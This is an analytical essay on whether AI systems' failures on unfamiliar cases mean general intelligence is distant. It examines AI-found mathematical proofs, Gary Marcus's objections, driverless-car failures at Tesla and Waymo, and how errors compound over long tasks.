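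A famous problem makes a better test than an obscure one. If specialists have worked on a problem for decades, they have probably tried the obvious ways of applying known techniques. An obscure problem may be open only because few people have tried it, or it may already have been solved. The mathematician Thomas Bloom keeps an online list of problems posed by Paul Erdős, and 111 of them changed from open to solved between the start of 2024 and August 2025. According to Quanta Magazine (2026), some of these had been solved years before the list was updated.

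### From unit distances to the Riemann hypothesis

In a 3 × 3 grid with unit spacing, 12 pairs of points are exactly one unit apart. Erdős conjectured in 1946 that, for large numbers of points, no arrangement produces many more such pairs than a well-chosen grid does. In May 2026 OpenAI published a counterexample found by an internal model, and nine outside mathematicians verified it. The Decoder reports that a week later human researchers adapted the main technique behind the counterexample to disprove another major conjecture, so the model's idea was evidently useful beyond the original problem.

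The Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939, was settled in July. It concerns functions built from polynomials, such as the one that turns (x, y) into (x + y², y). The Jacobian determinant measures how much a function stretches small regions around each point. For this function it is 1 everywhere, and the function has an inverse made of polynomials, which turns (x, y) into (x − y², y). The conjecture was that every polynomial function with a constant, nonzero determinant has such an inverse.

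Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a three-dimensional counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture that the company's model Claude Fable had found. Checking it takes only the algebra needed to compute the determinant and confirm that the map sends two different points to the same point. Roytburg (2026) reports in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’* that mathematicians had done this by the next morning. Terence Tao observed in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that brute force would have been very unlikely to find it.

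In September OpenAI announced that an internal model had solved one of the Millennium Prize Problems by showing that the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI took up the problem after learning which method he and Alpöge were using on a related one. Scientific American reports that OpenAI denied all the allegations. If Buckmaster is right, the approach may have come partly from people.

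OpenAI's next release, on 6 October, covered most areas of mathematics. Häggström (2026), in *What I write about the day after the most earth-shattering event*, counts 722 papers in 372 groups. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems, so the model produced results on about 9% of them. It fully solved 63% of the 372 and settled special cases of another 27%. The average result took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, which Leech and colleagues put very roughly at $100 to $1,000. OpenAI says almost all the results came from one AI agent given one prompt, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026).

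About 42% of the October results came with a complete proof in Lean, the proof-checking language. Within four days of the release, OpenAI withdrew three proofs and repaired 14 others. Lean can check that a proof establishes a formal statement, but a person still has to check that the statement means the same as the original problem. Leech and colleagues note that nobody had yet done so.

The Riemann hypothesis followed on 20 November. In its simplest form, it is the claim that the number of primes up to n differs from a standard estimate by no more than about √n, apart from a factor that grows very slowly. When n is a trillion, for example, there are about 37.6 billion primes, and √n is only a million. The hypothesis is equivalent to the claim that all the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, apart from some well-understood ones, lie on a single vertical line.

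One of the October results had already shown that every zero lies within 3/8 of that line. Mathematicians had previously known only that the distance is less than 1/2. Aaronson (2026) says in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that this weaker result has most of the consequences for number theory that the full hypothesis would have.

Alpöge and Claude produced the full proof together and released it as 17 million lines of Lean, with no ordinary paper. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities published *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), in which the volunteers who maintain Lean's library certified the proof as correct. They confirmed that the library states the hypothesis correctly, that the code compiles and proves exactly that statement, and that several independently written checkers accept the proof.

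Using several checkers matters because bugs in Lean have let through proofs that 0 = 1, as Aaronson points out. For two of the checkers there is even a formal guarantee that no false proof can get through, provided set theory itself is sound. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) also confirmed that the library files were identical to the official copies, so nobody had changed a definition.

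On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than half a per cent of the original length. It proves the same five theorems, including a generalisation of the hypothesis. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that six checkers accepted this version too.

### How far the arguments depart from known methods

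Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) gives the clearest public account of how Claude finds an argument, in its description of a smaller result from August. Jarred Sumner, a staff member who is not a mathematician, told an unreleased version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis. Claude did not prove it, but did prove that at least 67.2% of the nontrivial zeros of the zeta function lie on the critical line, up from the previous record of 41.6%.

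The argument starts from a quadratic form that goes back to André Weil, a rule that assigns a number to every function in a certain space. Zeros on the line produce directions in the space where this number is positive, and zeros off the line produce directions where it is negative. To show that many zeros are on the line, Claude needed a lower limit on the size of the part of the space where the number is positive.

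Such a limit can come from two totals. In the simplest case, suppose a list of numbers adds up to a positive total S, and their squares add up to Q. Then at least S²/Q of the numbers must be positive. If S is 100 and Q is 200, at least 50 of them are positive. Fewer positive numbers would have to be larger to reach 100, and their squares would then add up to more than 200. Claude used an inequality of this general type for the quadratic form. The total of the squares becomes a calculation about primes that number theorists know how to do.

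Most of the ingredients were already in the literature. Hugh Montgomery introduced several of the techniques in 1973, but they depended on the Riemann hypothesis being true. Baluyot, Goldston, Suriajaya and Turnage-Butterbaugh had recently removed that assumption, and Claude combined their work with a 2000 paper by Enrico Bombieri. According to Anthropic, the new step was to treat the whole space, positive and negative parts together, without simplifying it first. In the terms used for outliers, this argument is new in structure.

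Claude first tried 650 ideas, none of which worked. Sumner told it to try again, and it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself. Two copies developed the main ideas behind the result, 13 contributed to those ideas, and 30 tried to find new ones and failed. Others checked the reasoning and searched 54 papers to see whether anyone had already published the result. This was a search, but the copies had to come up with the candidates themselves, whereas a chess program chooses from a list of legal moves.

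The proof of the Riemann hypothesis seems to go further beyond known methods. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the announcement, in which Alpöge calls the argument a descendant of one by Sergei Stepanov. Stepanov's argument proves an analogue of the hypothesis in which polynomials take the place of whole numbers. It limits how many solutions an equation can have by constructing a polynomial with a repeated zero at each one. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, counting repeats, so if it has a tenfold zero at every solution, there can be at most 100 solutions.

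The difficulty is that repeated zeros depend on derivatives, and there is no obvious way to differentiate a whole number. Alpöge had found a simplified setting where two ideas could be combined, and guided the work to a similar situation for the real problem. There the pair tried to imitate repeated zeros with a chain of theta lifts, which are a standard way of turning one highly symmetrical function into another. For a sum over primes up to X, Claude suggested a chain of √X lifts, or 1,000 when X is a million. Alpöge thought this suggestion alone would astonish mathematicians.

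The chain leads to an upper limit on certain sums over primes. *How the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis is put together* (2026) explains the remaining steps, which are well understood. The limit rules out any zero to the right of the line, and because the zeros are symmetrical about the line, it rules out any to the left too.

Stepanov's method and theta lifts are both decades old, but using such a long chain of lifts in place of repeated zeros appears to be new. It is too early to say how important the idea is. Williams (2026) writes in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that the proof is so long, broad and rough that it is impossible to tell whether its ideas will be useful elsewhere. Rubinstein's guide for human readers is 265 pages long and depends on thirteen hypotheses it does not prove, though the Lean version proves the theorem.

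Mathematicians have had a similar experience with some of the October proofs. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer describes a favourite trick that replaces one kind of geometric space with an object from another field. OpenAI's model used the trick, and two papers that built on it, to solve two problems that Sauer thought "could not be farther apart".

Mathematicians routinely reuse published techniques and are not faulted for it. A model's success in doing so counts against a strong version of Marcus's premise about cases far from the training examples. If a model can apply a technique from one field to a distant one and prove something that specialists could not, its failures must start far from the training data. But the type of task was familiar. Training data includes many theorems with their proofs, so a new theorem is less foreign to models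 than a game without instructions was to the models of early 2026.

### The share of counterexamples

The results of May and July were both counterexamples, so a sceptic could suspect that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples. A counterexample is a single object, which a computer can often search for and check, whereas a general proof has to cover infinitely many cases.

The best evidence against this is a count in djbinder's LessWrong post *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), which ranks open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the 100 most-discussed problems, 32 were resolved in the six months to early December 2026, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. The previous record for a whole year was four. Among the top 300, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the previous decade. The proportion is similar in the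 October release, where 78 of the 372 results are counterexamples.

The count is a limited measure of ability. A frequently mentioned problem is famous but not necessarily hard, and people helped with some of the solutions. Companies also choose which problems to attempt and which successes to publish. OpenAI's model produced no publishable result on roughly nine in ten of the problems in its October batch, so it can't be relied on to solve a given open problem on request. But the mix of successes is close to the human one, whereas the counterexample theory predicts a lopsided mix.

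### What Marcus makes of the results

The day after the October release, Marcus complained that OpenAI had not disclosed its procedure, its failure rate or how it trained the model. The complaint was fair. The failure rate is now roughly known, but some of the complaint still applies, because only ten of the proofs came with their prompts and a summary of the model's attempts. Marcus also asked whether the system had produced its proofs in one go or by repeated correction. The statement about a single agent and a single prompt only partly answers that, because an agent can correct itself many times before it finishes.

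His post of 22 November on the Riemann proof makes several objections. The first, that AI could not have done it alone, is probably right about this proof. Alpöge worked on it with Claude for weeks, building on one of OpenAI's October results, and chose the setting in which Claude's later ideas worked. Claude failed when it attempted the problem in August with only encouragement from Sumner.

The claim that AI needs human guidance is much weaker when applied to mathematics in general. Claude broke a longstanding record even though Sumner supplied no mathematics, and OpenAI got hundreds of results with a single prompt. Human guidance may have made the hardest problem solvable this year, but many open problems did not need it.

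Marcus also says that the solution "depended heavily" on Lean and its library, mathlib. A proof checker helps a model by flagging wrong steps, but it cannot supply the idea of replacing repeated zeros with a chain of theta lifts. The library provides established mathematics, much as textbooks do for people. More than half of the October results had no complete Lean proof, so the model can succeed without one, although it may have used Lean during training or while working on the problems.

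Lean improves reliability. When the Riemann proof came out, Aaronson noted that nobody had needed to retract an AI result with a Lean certificate, while several results without one had been retracted. This supports Marcus's case for neurosymbolic AI, but since combining language models with Lean already works, it is also harder to argue that the remedy for outliers is far away.

Another objection is that the proof may not be innovative. Marcus noted that it was 250,000 pages long and that he had not heard of any new techniques in it. Three days later, the 76,000-line version showed that most of that length was unnecessary. Alpöge's announcement had also described at least one idea that looks new, though Alpöge took part in the work and other mathematicians have yet to assess the idea. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) expects that people who understood the ideas in the October papers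 could use them to do all sorts of new things. Human researchers already did this once in May, when they reused the unit distance technique.

Finally, Marcus compares the proof to Deep Blue's 1997 chess victory over Garry Kasparov, an impressive use of brute force that did not generalise to much else. The comparison fits badly in one respect, because Deep Blue could only play chess, for which IBM gave it special chips and hand-written chess knowledge. Claude is a family of general-purpose language models, and people use related models to write software and answer questions about law.

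Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, prefers a comparison with Move 37, the move by the program AlphaGo that surprised Go experts in 2016. That comparison captures the surprise better, but AlphaGo could only play Go, so it gives no more reason than the chess program Deep Blue to expect the skill to transfer to other tasks. A general-purpose model can also have a narrow talent. Marcus's strongest point is that most work lacks the automatic test of success that mathematics has, and this point does not depend on the chess analogy.

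### Whether the ability extends to other fields

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about advanced AI for decades, draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same fact. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, he argues that the methods should generalise to "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test", including at building AI. He adds that people could previously ask whether AI was solving famous problems that happened to suit it, but that the Riemann hypothesis was the problem people had most often named in advance as a warning sign.

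Marcus and Yudkowsky both think that clear tests of success explain much of the progress. They disagree about how widely the methods will apply, which depends partly on how much of the world's work has such tests.

Reinforcement learning may need a very large number of attempts, so the test of each attempt has to be fast and cheap as well as definite. A program can check a proof or run code in seconds or hours. A clinical trial also gives a fairly definite answer, but it can take years, and nobody can run a million of them to train a model. After a negotiation, people may never agree on whether a different approach would have got a better deal. Yudkowsky's claim is therefore most plausible for software and parts of AI research, and Marcus's doubts are most plausible for medicine and business.

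Training on checkable problems could still help in other fields if a model learns habits such as testing its own ideas or abandoning a bad approach. The results can't show whether this happens, because they are all in mathematics and theoretical computer science. Williams raises the possibility of AI that solves the hardest mathematical problems but struggles to plan a wedding. The knowledge tests from the same autumn somewhat support this possibility, since two leading models still often guessed when they did not know a fact.

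A direct test would compare a model before and after training on mathematics, using work that no program can grade, such as diagnosing unusual patients from their full records. Doctors would judge the answers without knowing which version wrote them. A large improvement would be good evidence that the skill transfers. If the model improved only at mathematics and code, Marcus would be right that success there is little evidence of how models handle outliers elsewhere.

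## Rare situations on the road

Driverless cars are Marcus's main practical example of the outlier problem. Most driving systems use neural networks trained on camera images and other sensor readings, usually alongside maps and hand-written software, rather than LLMs. Their record therefore tests the general claim that systems which learn from examples fail on unfamiliar cases, but it is weaker evidence about LLMs in particular. Driving also lacks the quick, harmless test of success that mathematics has, because a car on a real road gets only one attempt.

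### The overturned trailer

At about 2:30 a.m. on 5 May 2021, Steven Hendrickson was on his way to work in Fontana, California, when his Tesla Model 3 hit an overturned truck on the freeway. He died at the scene. According to ABC7's *Fatal Tesla crash on 210 Freeway near Fontana prompts investigation* (2021), the truck had overturned five minutes earlier, and the Tesla badly injured the truck's driver and a motorist who had stopped to help. The Associated Press reported the Highway Patrol's preliminary finding that Autopilot "was engaged" before the crash. Autopilot steers and controls the car's speed, but the driver has to watch the road and be ready to take over.

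Marcus took the example from a Wall Street Journal video, and VoiceTube hosts a transcript. The newspaper obtained video and partial data from the crash and asked experts to analyse them. Philip Koopman, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, said that these systems tend to go wrong on things like an overturned double trailer, which this one had not been trained on. The system "just didn't know what it was," he said. The trailer's lights were in unusual positions, but a person would have seen that something big was in the road. Marcus adds that a car should follow a general rule against running into big things, whether or not it has encountered a trailer in that orientation before.

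Koopman's explanation is plausible, but the public evidence doesn't establish it. Tesla says the car began braking before the impact and had warned Hendrickson 19 times to keep his hands on the wheel. He had posted videos of himself riding with his hands off the wheel, according to Insurance Journal's *California Crash Victim Posted Videos Riding in Tesla on Autopilot* (2021). The car could have braked late because the network couldn't identify the trailer or because the cameras got a poor view of it in the dark. In a similar crash near Los Angeles that year, one of a Tesla's cameras picked up a crashed pickup truck and another did not. A former employee who had labelled images for Tesla told the newspaper that the cameras were badly calibrated. Retraining the network on pictures of overturned trailers and replaying the approach would help distinguish these explanations, but outsiders don't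 have the network or the full data.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, opened a special investigation of the Fontana crash, CNBC reported. *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), which gives NHTSA's main findings on Autopilot, covers 956 crashes and doesn't mention Fontana by name. In 211 of them, the front of a Tesla struck a vehicle, object or person in its path, and 14 people died. NHTSA found that crashes were often severe when Autopilot met something it couldn't detect or plan for and the driver wasn't paying attention. In 59 of the 109 crashes where NHTSA could measure the timing, an attentive driver would have seen the hazard at least five seconds before impact.

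Many of the obstacles were much more ordinary than an overturned trailer. Police cars are a common sight, though they rarely stand still in a freeway lane. NHTSA began investigating because Teslas kept hitting emergency vehicles stopped at the scene of an earlier accident. *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022) examined 16 crashes into emergency and road-maintenance vehicles. Automatic emergency braking came on in about half of them, so some part of the car's software had often detected an obstacle, if only at the last moment.

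### Why rare events dominate

Human drivers rarely crash. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the American average at about 2.1 police-reported crashes per million miles, and the fatality rate at 1.1 to 1.4 per 100 million miles.

Suppose there are 10,000 kinds of odd event, such as a mattress falling off a lorry or a horse loose on a slip road, and each kind occurs once in 100 million miles. A driver would then meet an odd event every 10,000 miles on average. If one in 10,000 of these events killed somebody, they would cause one death per 100 million miles, which is nearly the total death rate for human drivers. A car that drove perfectly in ordinary traffic and got through 99.9% of odd events without a death would still be at least seven times as deadly as the average driver.

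A fleet gains experience with any one kind of unusual event slowly. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, said early in 2026 that its cars drove over 4 million miles a week. At that pace the fleet would meet about 400 unusual events a week, but each kind only once every 25 weeks on average. After 270 million miles, roughly Waymo's total by the middle of 2026, it would have met each kind an average of 2.7 times. If the events are independent, the chance of never having met a given kind is e^−2.7, or about 7%, so about 670 of the 10,000 kinds would still be new to the fleet. In its first million driverless miles, which Waymo (2023) reported on, the fleet could have expected to meet only about 100 of the 10,000.

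With these numbers, a person who drives 10,000 miles a year for 50 years would meet only about 50 of these events, nearly all for the first time. The numbers are invented, and real events are not all equally rare. People evidently handle most such events without having practised them, but Marcus doubts that a neural network can.

### The safety record

Waymo operates in 15 US cities, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026), and had 4,488 vehicles in November 2026. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* reports that Waymo grew from 10,000 rides a week in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025. Its four million miles a week are still only about one in every 15,000 miles driven in the US.

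The table shows how much lower Waymo's crash rates were than those of human drivers, regardless of who was at fault.

| Driverless miles compared | Crashes with serious injuries | Crashes with any injury |
|---|---|---|
| 7.1 million | – | 80% lower |
| 56.7 million | 85% lower | – |
| 170 million, to December 2025 | 92% lower | 82% lower |
| 220 million, to March 2026 | 94% lower | 82% lower |
| 270 million, to June 2026 | 95% lower | 82% lower |

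Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo published the 56.7-million-mile study in the peer-reviewed journal Traffic Injury Prevention in 2025. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), which summarises this study and the 7.1-million-mile one, reports that the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. The figures in the last three rows come from Waymo's own updates. In the latest, Waymo reports 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had. With an 82% reduction, that implies about 185 crashes, compared with about 1,025 for human drivers.

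Insurance claims provide a partly separate check. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles that found 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for bodily injury. Compared with recent cars that have driver-assistance features, the reductions were still 86% and 90%, so little of the difference comes from Waymo's cars being newer.

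The serious-injury figures rest on very few crashes. Waymo's dashboard to March 2026 implies about three, compared with 50 at the human benchmark rate, a 94% reduction. With so few crashes, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 82% to 99%, allowing for chance alone. Deaths are too rare to compare with much confidence, because human driving at the national rate would lead to only three or four in 270 million miles. *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem* (Hawkins, 2026) reports that some safety advocates call the company's data incomplete.

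Waymo also chooses where its cars go. Comparing them with human drivers in the same areas over the same period partly corrects for this, but according to Waymo's description of its method, the human benchmarks are for surface streets. They are therefore of little use for judging how the cars drive on freeways, where the company had most of its trouble in 2026.

Even with these limits, there is strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people than human drivers do on ordinary city streets. The reduction in injury crashes was about the same after 270 million miles as after 7 million, even though the service had spread to more cities.

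### What the cars still got wrong

American drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights. Some Waymo cars stopped but drove on before the bus had turned off its lights or folded away its stop sign, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). In December 2025, Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles to update their software. The school district in Austin, Texas, recorded its 24th Waymo violation on 12 January, according to *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, 2026). The NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, opened an inquiry. Education Week (2026) reports that districts in Austin and Atlanta asked Waymo not to offer rides during the hours when pupils travel.

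On faster roads, a Waymo car that detected a flooded lane that might be impassable may have slowed down without stopping, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Waymo's interim remedy was to tighten its weather limits and update its maps.

Errors in freeway construction zones proved harder to fix. In six incidents in the Phoenix area in April, Waymo cars drove past ramp-closure signs and into construction zones, and on one day in May, seven cars drove between lane-closure cones near San Francisco (The Washington Times, 2026). Waymo paused freeway rides, and in mid-June it began installing software meant to detect and avoid such zones (*Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones*, 2026). Freeway rides resumed later in the year.

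Waymo cars then made the same kind of mistake again, in 11 more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 9 November, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). None caused a collision or an injury. On 6 November, another Waymo car tried to pass police vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic, and an officer had to swerve in front of it. California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways on 11 November, and the company also withdrew from freeways in its other markets. The state wants proof that the cars can reliably handle construction zones and emergency vehicles before it lifts the ban, according to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

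Waymo then recalled all 4,488 vehicles twice. One recall was issued because cars did not stay stopped when a police officer signalled by hand, which Waymo had fixed before it filed the notice. The other concerned closed freeway lanes, and the only remedy so far is to keep the cars off freeways.

Koopman's explanation of the Fontana crash only partly fits these failures. The cars had detected the school buses, since they stopped for them, and they had also detected the flooded lanes. The errors came afterwards, in deciding what to do. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives two possible causes for the construction-zone incidents of the spring. Either the car did not recognise the zone, or it gave too much priority to avoiding some other hazard on the freeway. Only the first is a failure to recognise something unfamiliar, since the second could happen even if the car had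 identified every cone correctly.

School buses and roadworks are also not very rare. Millions of children ride school buses, and regular drivers often pass roadworks. The difficulty may be that lanes can be closed in so many ways that each closure is a new arrangement of familiar cones, signs and vehicles. If so, these are outliers in structure. The problem returned after a software update, which supports Marcus's view that developers often fix individual examples without fixing the whole class of problem. The evidence would be stronger if Waymo had published how many closed lanes its cars handled correctly before and after the update.

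### How developers deal with the tail

Developers have several ways to cope with rare events. Some help a car handle situations it has never encountered, and others make sure it doesn't have to.

The most direct method is to collect examples from the fleet, label them and retrain the networks. This works well for moderately rare events but badly for extremely rare ones. If a network needed 100 examples of something that occurs once in 100 million miles, the fleet would have to drive 10 billion miles, which would take 48 years at 4 million miles a week. A fleet a hundred times larger would need about six months. Collecting data mostly turns outliers into ordinary cases, as the sketches in CLIP's training data did, though varied examples can also help networks handle new outliers.

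Once engineers have thought of an overturned trailer, or a car has encountered one, they can simulate thousands of versions with different angles, lighting and traffic, which can shorten the wait for real examples. Waymo also uses reconstructions of fatal crashes to test what its software would have done. But as with any puzzle generator, engineers cannot simulate an event they have not thought of. Researchers are also working on systems that need fewer local examples. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026), for example, is about training without recordings of people driving in each new city.

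Extra sensors help with unfamiliar objects in a more general way. Lidar sends out laser pulses and times their return, so it measures the distance to a solid surface whether or not the software can name the object. A trailer lying on its side reflects the pulses just as an upright one does. A car with lidar and a rule against driving into anything large has almost exactly the abstraction that Marcus asked for. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, has dismissed lidar as expensive and unnecessary. Tesla relied mainly on cameras, so the Fontana crash is weaker evidence about driverless cars in general. But lidar's distance measurements aren't enough for a car to work out what a row of cones or a policeman's raised hand means.

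Hand-written rules also generalise, because a rule such as "stay stopped while the bus's red lights flash" applies to every bus on every street. But they depend on the networks to recognise the bus and its lights, and two sensible rules can conflict. Swerving away from debris might take a car into a closed lane, for example, so some part of the software has to prioritise one rule over the other. NHTSA's report on the construction zones doesn't specify whether engineers set the faulty priorities or the software learned them in training.

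When a car is unsure, it can stop and request help from a remote worker, who looks through its cameras and suggests what to do. In those cases the person does the generalising. This method works only if the car detects its own uncertainty and has time to wait. At 65 miles an hour a car covers nearly 300 metres in ten seconds, so a remote worker could hardly have prevented the Fontana crash. A rare event can also affect many cars at once. If a power cut turned off the traffic lights across a city, hundreds of cars might request help within a few minutes.

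Finally, a company can restrict where and when its cars drive. Waymo did this in response to floods and closed freeway lanes, and the maps-and-cities approach was a restriction from the beginning. Restriction removes the need to generalise but makes the service less useful. It also depends on people noticing which conditions to exclude, and with the floods and closed lanes they noticed only after the cars had made mistakes.

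Outsiders can't tell how much each method contributes to Waymo's safety record. The crash figures cover the whole operation, including its staff and restrictions, so they don't measure how well its neural networks alone would handle something new.

### Late, but without a general solution

Critics who expected a long delay were right. In April 2019, Musk said that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. More than seven years later, Waymo's entire fleet is less than half a per cent of that number. The summary of Marcus's article for Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, describes edge cases, which are much the same as outliers, as "a serious, unsolved problem, $100 billion later." The freeway incidents show that part of the problem remains.

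A system that handled 99% of miles well was evidently much further from deployment than it looked. The situations it handled badly were individually rare, but each new type of road added more of them, and a demonstration on a sunny afternoon would include hardly any. People who use average performance to forecast the automation of other dangerous work could easily make the same mistake. Rare failures matter less in work where errors do little harm or someone can catch them in time, so a model that gets one draft in a hundred wrong may still be very useful.

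Waymo carries paying passengers without a driver, and its cars injure far fewer people than human drivers do on the streets where the two can be compared. That record counts against Marcus's essay, which treats driverless cars as money wasted by people who had not understood outliers. Waymo achieved it by combining learned networks with better sensors, explicit rules, human help and limits on where the cars go. Part of that combination resembles the neurosymbolic approach Marcus favours.

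The example gives less support to people who expect more training data to be enough. Waymo's cars had driven well over 200 million driverless miles before they again entered closed freeway lanes that autumn, and the company responded by taking them off freeways. A taxi company can do that and still have a business on city streets, but whether a similar approach could ever amount to general intelligence depends on how many situations the system is allowed to avoid.

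## Whether failure on outliers means general intelligence is far off

A taxi company can keep its driverless cars off roads they handle badly, but a system meant to do most human work would have to deal with unfamiliar situations, because nearly every job produces them. A bookkeeper might get an invoice in two currencies from a company that has since changed its name, or a nurse might meet a patient whose symptoms don't fit any one illness.

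Models sometimes succeed on cases unlike their training examples. They have learned unfamiliar games and proved new theorems. Marcus's first premise is therefore false if it means that models always fail on such cases, but his argument is much stronger if it means that they fail on them far more often than on familiar ones. Suppose that is true, long jobs contain many unfamiliar steps, and one bad step can ruin a job. A model could then do well on short tests and still be unable to replace an employee. If nobody knows how to lower the failure rate quickly, AGI could be a long way off.

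### How errors add up over a long task

Suppose a task has 200 steps, 1% of steps are unfamiliar, and the model fails on half of those. It then fails on 0.5% of all steps. If any failure ruins the task and the failures are independent, the model completes the task with probability 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 37%. Halving the failure rate raises this to about 61%.

| Steps that go wrong | Success over 200 steps | Success over 2,000 steps |
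|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.25% | 61% | 0.7% |
| 0.1% | 82% | 14% |
| 0.01% | 98% | 82% |

To have the same chance of finishing a task ten times as long, a model needs a failure rate per step ten times lower, which supports the sceptics. But by the same arithmetic, halving the failure rate from 0.5% to 0.25% per step doubles the length of task a model can finish half the time, from 138 steps to 277. Ordinary improvements could therefore quickly let models finish much longer tasks, even without a general solution to outliers.

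These figures assume that mistakes are never fixed. Human programmers make mistakes all day, but they finish their work because they fix most of them. If a model notices and repairs 80% of its failed steps, only 0.1% of steps stay wrong, and it completes the 200-step task 82% of the time, even though it is no better at unfamiliar steps on the first attempt.

A model has to detect a mistake before it can repair it. A crashed program is easy to detect, but a letter that misstates what a client wants produces no error message. Outliers are a particular problem because a model that mistakes an unfamiliar case for a familiar one has no reason to check its answer.

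Retrying also helps only if the second attempt differs from the first. If the model has a 50% chance of succeeding on each attempt at an unfamiliar step, independent of earlier attempts, three retries cut its chance of failing that step to one in sixteen, and it completes the whole task 88% of the time. If it fails on the same steps every time, its completion rate stays at 37%.

Real models are somewhere in between. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, tested a GPT-5 agent on software tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that the agent always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Retries could help with the mixed third if there is a way to identify the successful attempt. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, so newer models will have different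 proportions.

### How much experience a model needs

In November 2025, Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that models generalise dramatically worse than people. As one example, he said that a teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours.

The gap is clearest in language. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens, while a 13-year-old has encountered about 100 million words. After converting tokens to words, the models were trained on roughly 100,000 times as much text.

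Sutskever suspects that people have a better learning method than language models do. A common reply is that evolution did much of a child's training in advance, and he accepts that this may explain vision and movement. But he points out that people also learn mathematics and programming reliably, and these are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them.

Llama needed 15 trillion tokens for its initial training, but a finished model can learn a new task from less experience than a person needs. GPT-6 Astra, for example, learned most levels of the ARC-AGI-3 games in fewer moves than the median human tester. For automating a job, the experience needed to learn a new task matters more than the amount of initial training data, since a developer pays for training once and can then copy the result. The amount of training data still matters in fields where trillions of words of relevant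 material don't exist.

However, a model stores much of what it learns during a task only in its notes or recent text, and may lose it when the task ends. What an employee learns in the first six months, by contrast, improves all their later work. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, says that models lack basic learning abilities and that this limits their productivity. He calls it "totally wrong" to think that a system like GPT-6 could automate all white-collar work, even though he expects superintelligence by 2030.

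Sutskever does not think AGI is very far off either. In the same interview, he estimated that a system that learns as well as a person, and then surpasses people, was five to 20 years away. So a person can believe that models generalise badly and that something important remains to be invented, and still expect the invention fairly soon.

### Whether AGI needs a general solution

Marcus is right that developers have no general solution to outliers, but people don't have one either. Doctors miss rare diseases, and experienced drivers panic on ice. A system could become generally intelligent by failing on unfamiliar cases less and less often, even if it never stopped failing on them entirely. Marcus replies that developers fix individual examples and leave the class of errors in place. The evidence for this is mixed. Irrelevant sentences now confuse the better models much less than they once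 did, but Waymo's cars went back to driving into closed freeway lanes after a software update.

To compare models with people fairly, researchers would have to give both the same unfamiliar cases, the same time and the same tools. In such comparisons, models would probably do badly on visual puzzles and well on new turn-based games.

Marcus wants AGI to be as reliable as a computer, not just a person. A stronger argument for a higher standard is that the same number of errors can do different amounts of harm. If one radiologist in a hundred misreads a certain rare scan, most patients with that condition are unaffected. If every hospital uses the same model and it misreads the scan, the error may affect all those patients. A person who doesn't understand a case also tends to realise it and ask for help, whereas a model may carry on confidently. These are good reasons to be cautious about using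 AI in hospitals, but weaker reasons to think that AGI is distant, because a system can be generally intelligent and still be risky to rely on everywhere.

### Tools and the neurosymbolic claim

A model can also make up for poor generalisation by using tools such as search, code and proof checkers. Marcus doesn't dispute that this works. He thinks it vindicates his case for neurosymbolic AI, because programs and proof checkers are symbolic.

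How far Marcus is right depends on what "neurosymbolic" means. Broadly, it covers any language model that writes and runs code. These systems are now common and did not require a new kind of network. More narrowly, it means a system whose own reasoning uses explicit rules and variables, as he believes the human mind does. Nobody has shown that the leading models work this way internally, though some of them write down general rules as they work.

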